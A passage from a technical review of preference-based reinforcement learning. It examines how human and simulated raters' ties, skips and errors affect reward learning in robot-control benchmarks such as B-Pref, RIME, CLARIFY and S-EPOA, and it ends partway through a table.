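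Participants never saw randomly drawn pairs, so the study doesn't show that choosing queries by information gain produces easier questions than drawing them at random. In simulation, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random pairs did. The test for the ease ratings may also overstate their significance. It compared two separate samples, although every person had rated both kinds of query. If the samples consisted of single ratings, the test also counted 15 ratings from one person as 15 independent observations.

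Since participants answered both questions after each query, the data must contain pairs that looked different but were hard to choose between. Bıyık and colleagues report the two questions separately, so the number of such pairs is unknown. That number would have been useful because avoiding clips that look the same requires only a measure of visual similarity, while avoiding clips of equal merit requires some knowledge of what the rater wants.

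Participants had no tie or skip button. When they said they couldn't tell two clips apart, the system still recorded a preference for one of them and learned from it.

### A crowd of 2,033 raters

For *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,033 raters in 46 countries, far more than any of these studies. The raters compared clips of a simulated two-legged robot learning to stand, walk or run, and gave about 280,000 answers, an average of 138 each.

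The system collected answers in ten rounds, one every 20,000 steps of training. In each round it used disagreement sampling to pick 200 pairs of clips, and 50 people compared every pair. They could choose the first clip, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell". Metcalf and colleagues labelled each pair with the majority answer, threw out those labelled "cannot tell", and drew 100 of the remaining pairs at random to train the reward model. For comparison, they trained a second set of policies in the same way with a simulated rater that always chose the clip with the higher return.

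Metcalf and colleagues discarded at most 27 of the 200 pairs in a round, or 13.5%. This figure and the 60% in Kadokawa and colleagues' study measure different things. A pair stays in Metcalf and colleagues' data even if 20 of its 50 raters pressed "cannot tell", as long as another answer has the majority. Pairs of equal merit also stay in, with the half-and-half label, whereas Kadokawa and colleagues' participants had one button for both equal merit and being unable to tell.

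In the first round the robot had not yet learned anything about its task, so the same 200 pairs of clips could be used for standing, walking and running. For each task, people judged which clip was the better example. The crowd's label matched the simulated rater's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

These figures understate how often the crowd's stated preferences were right, because the simulated rater never called a tie, so every pair the crowd labelled "equal" counted as a mismatch. Chance errors by individual raters can't explain much of the gap. If each of 50 people independently picked the better clip just 60% of the time, their majority would be right on about 90% of pairs. The rest of the gap must come mostly from ties, from pairs on which people choose almost at random, or from raters whose shared preferences differ from the reward.

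Majority voting also limits how far the study's results apply to ordinary practice, where one person usually answers each query. The human labels here are much better than a single rater's would be, and each required 50 answers.

The table gives the scores of the trained policies. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much of the task's reward as one trained directly on that reward for the same number of steps. The first figure in each cell is for labels from the crowd, and the second is for labels from the simulated rater.

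| Task | After the first round | Average up to step 190,000 | Average from step 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, the policies trained on the crowd's labels scored higher than those trained on the simulated rater's, even though the simulated rater's labels agreed perfectly with the reward used for scoring. (The running scores near 1 are relative to a policy with equally little training, so they don't mean that the robot could run.) Averaged over all the rounds, the two sources of labels did about equally well. After the last round, at step 190,000, the policies trained on the crowd's labels scored slightly lower in running and much lower in standing.

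Metcalf and colleagues attribute the crowd's early lead to ties. At that stage both clips usually show a robot flailing, but the simulated rater still picks a winner from a tiny difference in return. Training on that label pushes the two scores apart, whereas a tie would keep them close. The explanation is sensible, but they infer it from comparing the two sets of labels. Retraining the reward model on the same human labels, with each tie replaced by a forced winner, would test it.

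### Are late queries harder?

One of Metcalf and colleagues' main findings is that labelling becomes harder for people as the robot's behaviour approaches the target. They cite as evidence the gap that opens after the last round. For walking, the crowd's labels also matched the simulated rater's less often in the last two rounds.

But agreement among the raters rose. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often raters give the same answer with how often they would do so by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Kappa was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. If people used the four buttons equally often overall, two randomly chosen raters would give the same answer on about 33% of pairs at the start and 59% at the end. The number of ties also fell slightly. Metcalf and colleagues conclude from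 these figures that choosing seems to get easier during training.

Kappa depends on which pairs people see, and the pairs changed. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that later pairs more often included one clip that was plainly better. People can easily agree that a robot on its feet is better than one on its back, but their answers don't help the reward model distinguish a good stride from a slightly better one. Later queries may therefore have been easier to answer but less useful. This probably isn't the full explanation, because disagreement sampling should avoid pairs that the reward model already ranks with confidence.

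The gap opens only when people stop giving answers. From step 190,000 the reward model stays fixed, while the policy trains for another 310,000 steps and can move into behaviour that no rater has judged. Metcalf and colleagues observe that the reward models trained on the crowd's labels generalised less well to unseen behaviour. That could reflect a weakness in the labels from all ten rounds, so it isn't good evidence that the last queries were especially hard. A few more rounds of feedback after step 190,000 would show whether the crowd could still correct the policy.

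The claim about difficulty fits the standing task, where the crowd did worst, least well. By the eighth round, most pairs in this task had high agreement, while walking and running had about as many pairs with low agreement as with high. Yet over the course of training, the crowd matched the simulated rater least often in standing. People tend to scatter their answers when a query is hard. These raters mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with the reward formula, which suggests that they shared an idea of good standing that differs from what the formula rewards.

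The claim is better supported for walking and running. In the last round of both tasks, ties were about as common as preferences, so many of the late pairs were close. The raters may simply have agreed that these pairs were close.

The study shows that agreement rose. It doesn't establish that people found late queries harder, and it contains no direct measure of difficulty, such as the ease ratings Bıyık and colleagues collected.

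### Training on the pairs people agree about

If disagreement among raters means that a label is unreliable, training only on pairs with high agreement should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first round of answers. They trained one reward model on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, one on the 100 with the lowest and others on 100 drawn at random, all from the 173 pairs left after discarding. The scores mean the same as in the previous table.

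| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 drawn at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst policy in every task. The highest-agreement pairs did clearly worse than random ones in standing and walking, and slightly better in running, by less than one standard deviation. The two selected sets each contained 100 of the 173 pairs, so they had 27 pairs in common. Sets with no overlap might have differed more.

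The result may be partly due to how the study scored agreement on a single pair, from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous preference. On this scale, a pair that splits the raters evenly seems to get the same score as a pair they all call equal, although they disagree only about the first. Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement scores would then remove most of the ties. In standing, this selection lowered the crowd's score from 0.66 to 0.55, almost exactly the 0.54 of the simulated rater that never calls a tie. In walking, the crowd's score fell even further, below the simulated rater's 0.69.

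Those numbers are consistent with Metcalf and colleagues' view that ties gave the crowd its early lead, but variety could also explain them. Pairs with a unanimous winner probably resemble one another, with one robot upright and the other on the ground, and 100 similar pairs are less useful than 100 varied ones. Either way, filtering by agreement removed useful data. In the first round only about 30 of the 200 pairs had even moderate agreement, so a strict filter would also have discarded most of the raters' work.

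The test covers a single round at the start of training, and each pair had 50 votes. With two or three votes per pair, a split vote would more often come from one person's mistake, and filtering might work better.

### What "accuracy" measures

Most of these studies call an answer accurate if it agrees with a reward function, which is available because researchers test their methods on tasks that already have one. Where people actually need preference learning, there is no such function to check answers against. The accuracy figures are therefore only as good as the test task's reward, which is often a rough tool for training robots and wasn't designed to describe what people want.

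In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) gave five volunteers a budget of 400 queries to teach a simulated robot arm to open a window. The screen showed each clip's total reward above it. The researchers call this number a "soft reference", acknowledging that people don't judge by total reward alone. The volunteers chose with the left and right arrow keys and were asked to avoid ties. Displaying the rewards makes accuracy even harder to interpret, because the match rate would partly measure how often the volunteers followed the numbers instead of overruling them.

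People might have had good reason to choose the clip with the lower return. Cao and colleagues give a formula for this task that combines how far the window has opened with how close the robot's hand is to the handle, and both must be high for a good score. Suppose that in one clip the window is fully open, but the hand is as far from the handle as it was at the start. This earns 1 point per step out of a possible 10. In another clip the window is only half open, but the hand is on the handle, which earns at least 3 points per step. Most people who want an open window would choose the first clip, and a study that measured accuracy by return would count that choice as an error.

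The reward for the walking robot has a different gap. It rises with speed up to 1 metre per second and then stays level, so running scores as high as walking. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that the robot they had trained to walk from human labels was actually running, with both feet off the ground at once. A rater who marked down a running robot in the walking task would have followed the instructions, but the reward formula would not have reflected that judgement.

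In one task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze. The human rater noticed which direction the robot was heading and gave the correct label, while the simulated rater, which used only reward, did not. Summed reward failed in the same way in the game described by Knox and colleagues.

These mismatches make the central result about close pairs harder to interpret. Accuracy may fall because people can no longer see the difference, or because they see it and want something slightly different from the reward. For example, a rater might care about smooth movement as well as return, with smoothness typically shifting the comparison by about 10 points in either direction. This rater would never hesitate or guess, and would give the same answers again the next day. But at the return differences Mu and colleagues used for walking, they would agree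 with the reward on more than 99% of pairs with a difference of 30, 84% of those with a difference of 10 and 54% of those with a difference of 1.

A falling match rate alone can't separate these two explanations, but other measurements can:

- Showing some pairs twice would reveal guessing, because a rater who can't see a difference will often change their answer, while one with a different taste will repeat it.
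- Agreement between raters helps in a similar way. Guesses scatter, whereas a shared taste produces agreement with other people and disagreement with the reward, as in Metcalf and colleagues' standing task.
- Skips and ties show where raters themselves feel unsure. The 60% "can't decide" rate is better evidence of real difficulty than any of the accuracy figures, because it doesn't depend on whether the raters' answers were right.

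Accuracy is still useful when raters are judging by roughly the same goal as the answer key, because a mismatch is then more likely to be a genuine error. In an Atari game, the agreed aim is a high score, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) reports that people made labelling mistakes on 5 to 10% of queries. Kadokawa and colleagues gave raters a shared target by showing them a reference video.

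The difference between human answers and reward-based ones also affects which methods look good. *Preference Transformer* found that several older methods did better with simulated raters than with people on easy tasks such as running, and warned that tests with simulated raters can mislead. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one comparison method instead did far worse with simulated labels than with human ones. The paper concludes that researchers should not treat the two kinds of label as interchangeable.

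Simulated labels are still the usual choice. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses only simulated labels in its main experiments and tests labels from crowdworkers in an appendix. It suggests that crowdworkers' labels may mix the preferences of several kinds of people, which would make them hard to fit with methods designed for a single rater. If so, there may be no single reward function that agrees with most of the answers, and low accuracy would be a poor measure of how carefully people answered.

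Researchers can test a method without knowing the true reward by asking people to judge the resulting behaviour. At the end of the driving and tossing tasks, Bıyık and colleagues showed each participant two new behaviours, one optimised for the reward learned through information gain and the other for the reward learned through volume removal. Participants rated which fitted their preferences better, and in both tasks they significantly preferred the information-gain behaviour (p < 0.05). A method does well on this test only if its queries taught the robot something the person cared about. But the test can't identify which of the 30 answers were wrong, and it requires training a policy or planning a new behaviour for every participant. Bıyık and colleagues left it out for the Fetch robot because the planning would have taken too long.

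## Simulated raters: what skips and errors do to learning

Most studies of preference learning use simulated raters, mainly to save time. The robot-arm tasks in *B-Pref* use up to 20,000 queries per training run. At 4 seconds per query, a person would need about 22 hours to answer that many, and the benchmark averages results over ten runs for each combination of method, task and rater. Researchers can also use the reward function behind the simulated answers to score the trained policy.

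A simulated rater that always picks the clip with the higher return is unrealistic, so researchers add rules that make it skip, call ties or make mistakes. The choice of rule strongly affects the results.

### One query, eight raters

*B-Pref* has a perfect simulated rater and five others with one flaw each. *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* each add another flawed rater. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk and earns an average of 20 points per 50-step clip, out of a possible 50. A query shows two clips, one that earned 12.5 points and one that earned 11.

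| Rater | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Picks the higher return | First |
| *B-Pref*, skip | Skips if both returns are below 2 | First |
| *B-Pref*, equal | Calls a tie if the returns differ by less than 2 | Tie |
| *B-Pref*, mistake | Picks the higher return, then reverses 10% of answers | First, 90% of the time |
| *B-Pref*, random | Follows the Bradley-Terry probability | First, 82% of the time |
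| *B-Pref*, short-sighted | Gives later steps more weight | Depends on when the points came |
| *S-EPOA* | Answers at random if the returns are close | First, 50% of the time |
| *CLARIFY* | Skips if the returns differ by less than 10 (or 14) | Skip |

*B-Pref* uses a setting of 0.1 for both skips and ties, so the threshold of 2 points is 10% of what the current policy earns on average over the length of a clip. The threshold rises as the policy improves, so a clip that was good enough to compare early in training may later count as a failure.

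In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues use a similar formula but set the threshold at 50% or 70% of the average reward in their stored recordings. If those recordings also average 20 points per clip, the thresholds are 10 and 14 points. They call this percentage the "skip rate", although it isn't the share of queries the rater skips. Their simulated rater is essentially *B-Pref*'s equal rater with a threshold five to seven times as wide, and it discards ties. At the 70% setting, it could not choose between a clip worth 12.5 points and one worth nothing, which seems too strict. When Mu and colleagues themselves answered queries chosen by disagreement sampling on the walking task, they stated a preference on 53% of them, while their simulated rater at the 50% setting did so on 16%.

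*B-Pref*'s random rater makes most of its errors on close pairs, as people do, but its reliability depends on the scale of the reward. On the walking task, a gap of 4% of the maximum return is 2 points, and the rater picks the better clip 88% of the time. The robot-arm tasks give up to 10 points per step over clips of 25 steps, so a 4% gap is 10 points, and the rater is almost never wrong.

The short-sighted rater multiplies the weight of each step by 0.9 for every step that follows it. In a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry 65% of the weight. If the robot walks well and then stumbles in one clip, this rater may prefer the other clip even though it has a lower return.

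*B-Pref* describes its skip rater as skipping similar behaviours, although the rule tests for low returns. The description is partly right. Rewards on the walking tasks are never negative, so two returns that are both below 2 also differ by less than 2, and the equal rater would call every such pair a tie. But the skip rater skips near-ties only when both clips have low returns, so it still answers when the returns are 12.5 and 11.

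### Ties and skips against wrong answers

In 2021, *B-Pref* tested its raters with two learning methods. One was Christiano and colleagues' method with a newer training algorithm. The other was PEBBLE, which first lets the policy explore without labels so that the early queries show varied behaviour. It also rescores all past experience whenever the reward model changes. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skip and equal raters, but often did badly with the mistake and random raters. On Quadruped, where a four-legged robot learns to walk, skips and ties even led to better policies than perfect answers.

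*B-Pref* presents these results as charts. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers from its own runs of PEBBLE and a later method, MRN, with the same kinds of rater. Scores for the first two tasks are returns out of 1,000, and scores for hammering are success rates. Each score is an average over five runs.

| Task | Method | Perfect | Equal | Skip | Short-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
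| Walker | PEBBLE | 877 | 931 | 904 | 763 |
| Walker | MRN | 914 | 943 | 920 | 882 |
| Quadruped | PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 | 623 |
| Quadruped | MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 | 526 |
| Hammer | PEBBLE | 37% | 53% | 55% | 48% |
| Hammer | MRN | 67% | 44% | 52% | 42% |

PEBBLE again did better on Quadruped with skips and ties than with perfect answers, but MRN did slightly worse. PEBBLE's five runs with perfect answers had a standard deviation of 194 points, so its 156-point gain from skips could easily be due to chance. The safer conclusion is that skips and ties of this kind do little harm.

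Ties and skips might even help, because they avoid pushing apart the scores of nearly equal options, as a perfect rater does by always naming a winner. Metcalf and colleagues gave this reason for their human crowd's early lead.

Wrong answers are much more damaging. When Cheng and colleagues reversed 10% of the answers at random, PEBBLE's score on Walker fell to 749. With 30% reversed, it fell to 431, even though PEBBLE had twice as many queries. When the task was pressing a button with a robot arm, success fell from 100% with perfect answers to 93% with 10% reversed and 22% with 30% reversed.

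Information theory gives a similar ranking. Suppose a perfect answer to each query would be worth one bit, and something goes wrong on a random 30% of queries:

- If the rater skips them, 0.70 bits per query remain.
- If the rater guesses, half the guesses are right by luck, and 0.39 bits remain.
- If the rater gives the wrong answer every time, 0.12 bits remain.

The learner doesn't know which answers are wrong, so each error also makes the correct answers less trustworthy, while a skip affects only its own query. The differences are smaller when the options really are nearly tied, because even a correct answer then gives less than one bit of information.

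Researchers still use *B-Pref*'s raters. *To Go Far, Go Together*, which trains robots to suit many different users, applies all five flaws to every query. In four settings with 12 users, its plain method scored lower with flawed answers than with perfect ones in two, and higher in the other two. But the paper trains each reward model until it agrees with at least 90% of correct answers on held-out pairs. This removes most of the damage before the policy starts to learn, so the result is weak evidence of how much the flaws would otherwise harm learning.

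### More ties and better policies

A query rule can draw more ties than random choice and still lead to better learning. *B-Pref* found this on Quadruped, using PEBBLE, the equal rater and a budget of 2,000 queries. It compared random pairs with two rules based on the learner's uncertainty, disagreement sampling and a rule that picked pairs for which a single reward model's prediction was closest to 50/50. Both uncertainty rules drew more ties than random pairs did, and both led to higher returns. Choosing pairs to cover as many different behaviours as possible was no better than choosing at random.

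*B-Pref* suggests that the reward model learns more from uncertain queries. This agrees with the theory in the second section, where a tie is useful if the copies of the reward model do not yet all predict that the clips are equal. The benefit also depends on how the rater handles ties. The equal rater always recognises a tie, and training uses its answer. *S-EPOA*'s rater would answer the same queries at random, and *CLARIFY*'s would give no answer. *B-Pref*'s result therefore doesn't contradict the criticism in *S-EPOA* and *CLARIFY* that disagreement sampling wastes queries on close pairs.

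### When the rater skips most queries

*CLARIFY*'s main benchmark covers seven robot-arm tasks and two in which a robot runs or walks. Mu and colleagues compare six methods, and the table shows four of them. MR is a plain reward model, OPRL adds disagreement sampling, LiRE builds ranked lists of clips, and *CLARIFY* is designed to select pairs that the rater can tell apart. Each cell gives the result for the 50% threshold, then the 70% threshold. The last two rows show returns, and the others show success rates in per cent. The second column shows the score of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

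| Task | True reward | MR | OPRL | LiRE | *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a box | 95 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 7 | 4 / 8 | 29 / 18 |
| Turn a dial | 77 | 14 / 17 | 57 / 63 | 46 / 38 | 78 / 79 |
| Open a drawer | 99 | 50 / 46 | 73 / 47 | 63 / 39 | 84 / 79 |
| Pull a handle | 99 | 80 / 75 | 84 / 84 | 52 / 51 | 95 / 95 |
| Hammer a nail | 72 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 5 | 16 / 14 | 27 / 29 |
| Insert a peg | 88 | 9 / 5 | 22 / 24 | 22 / 23 | 24 / 23 |
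| Sweep an object | 79 | 23 / 17 | 61 / 52 | 57 / 56 | 68 / 60 |
| Run | 607 | 205 / 235 | 532 / 514 | 554 / 515 | 617 / 593 |
| Walk | 830 | 323 / 306 | 646 / 664 | 789 / 795 | 796 / 817 |

*CLARIFY* has the highest average in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Mu and colleagues also conclude from these results that skipping degrades the plain reward model's performance, but the benchmark cannot show this because it has no condition in which the rater answers every query. The policy trained on the true reward can't stand in for that condition, because it doesn't learn a reward from comparisons at all.

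Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% doesn't have a consistent effect either. Across all six methods and nine tasks, 30 of the 54 averages fall, 18 rise and 6 stay the same. Five of the unchanged averages belong to OPPO, a method that learns a policy without a separate reward model, and their standard deviations don't change either. Either those runs didn't depend on the answers, or the same runs appear under both thresholds.

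There is indirect evidence that heavy skipping does harm. Mu and colleagues improved on the LiRE study's stored recordings for three of the tasks, because every method would otherwise have failed with their rater. Their results on those tasks therefore can't be compared directly with LiRE's published ones. LiRE also had to discard close pairs in this benchmark, so the experiment doesn't test the simplest remedy, which is to keep them as ties.

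### Whether a skip uses up the budget

Studies that compare methods at a fixed number of queries need to say whether a skipped query counts. If it does, a method whose queries are often skipped trains on fewer answers. If it doesn't, every method gets the same number of answers, and the extra work falls on the rater. None of the studies in this section states its policy in words, but some of their algorithms give an indication:

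- *B-Pref*'s algorithm asks a fixed number of queries in each session and has no step for replacing the skipped ones, so skips appear to count.
- *CLARIFY*'s algorithm stops at a fixed total that appears to include skipped queries, as the first section mentioned.
- Cheng and colleagues use *B-Pref*'s skip rater without saying how they count its skips.
- *To Go Far, Go Together* discards skipped queries and doesn't say whether it draws new ones.

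So different accounting probably doesn't explain why skips look harmless in *B-Pref* and harmful in *CLARIFY*. A better explanation is which queries the raters skip, and how many. *B-Pref*'s rater skips only pairs of failures, and *B-Pref* doesn't report how often that happens. At the 50% threshold, *CLARIFY*'s rater skipped 50 to 64% of MR's queries and 68 to 87% of OPRL's on the four tasks for which Mu and colleagues give figures.

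If skips count toward the walking task's budget of 200 queries, OPRL trained on about 31 answers, MR on about 73 and CLARIFY on about 94. If skips did not count and each method needed 200 answers, OPRL's rater would have to watch about 1,280 pairs and CLARIFY's about 430.

OPRL nevertheless scored higher than MR on all nine tasks at both thresholds. On the four tasks with figures, it did so with fewer answers, which resembles *B-Pref*'s finding that uncertain queries can be worth asking even when the rater often can't choose. The size of OPRL's lead is doubtful, though, because elsewhere in the paper MR succeeds on 57% of attempts at turning the dial, not 14%, with the same threshold and number of queries.

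### Filtering out wrong answers

Since wrong answers do the most damage, some methods try to find and remove them. *RIME*, one of the best known, uses the current reward model to estimate how probable each answer is. It trains on answers with a high enough probability, ignores less likely ones, and reverses any with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

Cheng and colleagues derive the cutoff for trusting an answer from the loss on answers that the method already trusts. Suppose the reward model gives every correct answer a probability of at least 90%. It must then give every wrong answer a probability of at most 10%, and a cutoff at 10% separates the two groups. In terms of the loss, the cutoff is

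$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta_t s$$

where $\rho$ is the largest loss among the trusted answers at the last update and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A largest loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of about 90%, and the first two terms then give a cutoff at about 9.5%. The last term adds some tolerance, because new behaviour can make correct answers look surprising. Here $s$ is the spread of the losses, and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training.

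This reasoning fails for close pairs. If the best possible prediction gives the correct answer a probability of 55% and the wrong one 45%, no cutoff can reliably separate them. The filter can catch a rater who presses the wrong key on an obvious pair, but it has little information for detecting errors when the rater couldn't see a difference.

*RIME* works well on random reversals, which include many obvious pairs. With 30% of answers reversed, it scored 741 on Walker, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, and pressed the button successfully 80% of the time, compared with 22% for PEBBLE. But the filter doesn't make up for all the lost information. With 500 queries on Walker, *RIME*'s score fell from 909 at 10% errors to 493 at 30%. Doubling the queries at 30% errors raised it to 741, still well below 909. By the calculation above, an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong carries about 0.12 bits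 and one with a 10% chance carries 0.53, so matching the information would take about 4.5 times as many queries.

Cheng and colleagues' main comparison partly hides the harm that errors do to learning, because it gives the methods more queries as errors increase. For the hammer task, the budget rises from 20,000 queries at low error rates to 80,000 at 30%. A person answering one query every 4 seconds would need 89 hours for a single run at the 30% error rate.

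Methods designed to get more out of each answer can suffer more from errors. SURF lets the reward model label additional pairs when its predictions are confident. If the reward model has learned from wrong answers, its labels repeat the mistakes. Averaged over five error rates, SURF scored 211 on Walker, compared with 692 for PEBBLE.

Cheng and colleagues also tried *RIME* with people. Five students with no background in robotics answered queries about a one-legged robot learning to do backflips, with a budget of 100 queries. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row with *RIME*, which did much better than PEBBLE.

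If each answer had been wrong at random with a 40% chance, 100 answers would have carried about 3 bits of information, which seems far too little to teach a backflip. The disagreements were probably not random, so random reversals are a poor model of what these students did. Many of the disagreements may have been on close pairs, where an error matters less, or have reflected a different idea of a good backflip.

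### Errors that cluster on close pairs

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, test *RIME* with simulated raters whose errors depend on the clips. One rater makes more errors the more similar the two clips are. Another follows a rule called margin noise and wrongly answers exactly those pairs that the current reward model scores most alike. Others combine the two. Li and colleagues set the share of wrong answers at 10, 20, 30 or 40%, so that each rater makes as many errors as one that reverses answers at random.

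The table shows *RIME*'s average return over five runs. The first figure in each cell is for 10% errors and the second for 30%.

| Robot | Random errors | Similarity | Margin | Similarity and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 848 / 363 | 777 / 517 | 918 / 498 | 762 / 369 |
| HalfCheetah | 652 / 473 | 585 / 381 | 550 / 182 | 562 / 295 |
| Quadruped | 575 / 313 | 443 / 214 | 460 / 195 | 326 / 156 |

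Across all three robots and four error rates, *RIME* scored lower with similarity noise than with random errors in 8 of 12 cases. The same was true in 7 of 12 cases for margin noise and 9 of 12 for the combination. The strongest case was HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, which averaged 2 points with 40% margin errors and 309 with 40% random errors. On Walker, clustered errors often did less harm than random ones. On Quadruped, many of the differences were small relative to the variation between runs.

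Margin noise is harsher than human confusion because the simulated rater gives the wrong answer on every pair it targets, while a person who can't tell two clips apart guesses and is right about half the time. For guessing to produce 20% errors, a person would have to be unable to judge 40% of the pairs. The rule also uses the reward model's estimate of the gap between clips instead of the true gap. Early in training that estimate is poor, so the rater may give the wrong answer about two clips that any person could tell apart.

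A test with AI raters suggests that errors on similar pictures can be fairly harmless. Li and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles both images and text, compare pictures from a simulation in which a cart balances a pole. The smallest version gave the wrong answer 46% of the time, mostly on similar pictures. The policy trained on its answers scored −201 (higher is better), while one trained with the same rate of random errors scored −2,237. Two larger versions made fewer errors, and their policies did somewhat worse than those trained with random errors at the same rate. However, each of those results comes from a single run.

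These results are easier to reconcile if the harm from an error depends on the true difference in reward between the clips. Errors on near-ties do little harm to the policy (see the second section). An error about two behaviours that differ greatly in reward is harmful, and it is also hard to filter out if the reward model's prediction for the pair is uncertain.

Li and colleagues also compared *RIME* with three methods that have no filter, PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE (which encourages the policy to explore where the reward model is uncertain). *RIME* failed to come first in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. They take this as evidence that filters built for random errors may not generalise. But four equally good methods would each fail to come first in 75% of cases, and *RIME* did better than that on Walker and Quadruped. On HalfCheetah, clustered errors may not be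 the cause, because *RIME* and PEBBLE were already level in Cheng and colleagues' tests with random errors, averaging 602 and 605.

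## Methods that look for clearer queries

Filters such as RIME try to catch wrong answers after raters give them, but they have little evidence to use when the two clips are similar. S-EPOA, CLARIFY and DAPPER, all published in 2024 or 2025, instead send raters fewer such pairs. S-EPOA teaches the robot a range of distinct behaviours before the first query. CLARIFY searches a fixed store of recordings for pairs that look easy to judge, and DAPPER trains new policies that people should be able to tell apart from the old ones.

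Each method has to predict whether a person will be able to choose between two clips before anyone has seen them. Selecting the easiest pairs also risks collecting answers that add little information, because the reward model can often already predict them.

### S-EPOA: distinct skills before the first query

In S-EPOA, the policy has an extra input, $z$, which Mu and colleagues call a skill. The same network might crawl at one value of $z$ and hop at another. The method has four steps:

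1. Before any queries, the robot practises without a task. For reaching a state $s$ while using skill $z$, it earns a bonus of $\log q(s\mid z)-\log p(s)$, where $q(s\mid z)$ estimates how often that skill visits the state and $p(s)$ how often the robot visits it overall. A skill earns most in places that it visits often and other skills rarely do.
2. A small network, $R(z)$, learns to predict the total reward that the current reward model would give a whole run with skill $z$.
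3. The system draws pairs of clips made with different skills and gives each pair a score:
$$I=\bigl(1+|R(z_0)-R(z_1)|\bigr)\times\bigl(1+\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)\bigr)$$
4. The rater compares the pair with the highest score, and the reward model trains on the answer.

$\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)$ is the disagreement between copies of the reward model. The system rescales both the skill difference and the disagreement to between 0 and 1, so scores range from 1 to 4. A pair with the maximum on one scale and zero on the other scores 2. A pair halfway up both scales scores 2.25, so the rule ranks pairs with a moderate amount of both above pairs with only one.

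S-EPOA found more pairs that its simulated rater could judge than disagreement sampling did, but the gain varied by robot. On the two running tasks with two-legged robots, the share of such pairs rose from 24% to 46% and from 33% to 48%. For the four-legged robot, it rose only from 36% to 38% when walking and from 25% to 29% when running.

The test also favours S-EPOA. The simulated rater decides whether a pair is too close by comparing the returns of the two whole runs, which is almost exactly the difference that $R(z)$ is trained to predict. A person sees only 1.5 seconds of each run, and two skills with very different returns can look alike in that time. Mu and colleagues also checked the method by answering queries themselves, and their answers matched the reward more often with S-EPOA than with three other methods. That test had 20 answers per run and three runs per method.

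Clearer queries are probably not the main reason S-EPOA learns faster. Its practice phase lasts 500,000 or a million steps, compared with 9,000 for PEBBLE. This practice uses no rater time, but it gives the robot a long head start. On the four-legged running task, it also helped considerably with ordinary disagreement sampling. S-EPOA was faster even with a perfect rater, who would judge close pairs correctly anyway.

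S-EPOA also depends on data augmentation. Like SURF, it has the reward model label extra pairs, and it cuts each answered pair into several shorter ones. Without augmentation, S-EPOA did about as badly as PEBBLE on the same running task. S-EPOA scored 444 to SURF's 404 with 500 queries, and 507 to SURF's 488 with 2,000. Both gaps are smaller than the variation between SURF's own runs.

### CLARIFY: a map of clips drawn from answers and skips

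CLARIFY takes all its clips from old recordings, without running a robot. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each clip into 16 numbers. These numbers serve as coordinates, and the distance between two clips should indicate how easily a rater can choose between them.

Mu and colleagues train the encoder with two main losses. The ambiguity loss uses only whether the rater could choose:

$$L_{\text{amb}}=\text{average distance in skipped pairs}-\text{average distance in answered pairs}$$

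Minimizing this loss pulls together clips that the rater couldn't tell apart and pushes apart clips that they could. Used alone, the loss can overfit when there are few answers, or collapse the clips in skipped pairs onto a single point.

The quadrilateral loss uses which clip won. It takes two answered queries at a time. If $w_1$ beat $l_1$ in one query and $w_2$ beat $l_2$ in the other, then

$$L_{\text{quad}}=d(w_1,w_2)+d(l_1,l_2)-d(w_1,l_2)-d(w_2,l_1)$$

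where $d$ is the distance on the map. The loss falls when winners lie near winners, losers lie near losers, and the two groups are far apart. Because it works on combinations of queries, 100 answers provide 4,950 training examples.

A mediocre clip that beat a terrible one also counts as a winner, so some of these examples push training in the wrong direction. But better clips win more often, so the errors largely average out. When Mu and colleagues applied the loss to 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1, the resulting points were ordered smoothly from low to high.

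The quadrilateral loss, which learns from answered queries, contributes more than the ambiguity loss, which learns from skipped ones. On the sweeping task, the robot succeeded 40% of the time with neither loss, 53% with the ambiguity loss alone, 62% with the quadrilateral loss alone and 68% with both.

To choose queries, CLARIFY sorts past queries by map distance and calculates the share that the rater answered at each distance. Call this share $c$. It then calculates two weights for each distance, $\max(0,\,2c-1)$ and $c/(1-c)$, scales each set to add up to one, and averages them. New pairs enter the pool in proportion to this average weight. From the pool, CLARIFY picks the pairs on which copies of the reward model disagree most. A made-up example with three distances shows the effect of the weights:

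| Distance on the map | Share of available pairs | Rater can choose | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 50% | 20% | 4% |
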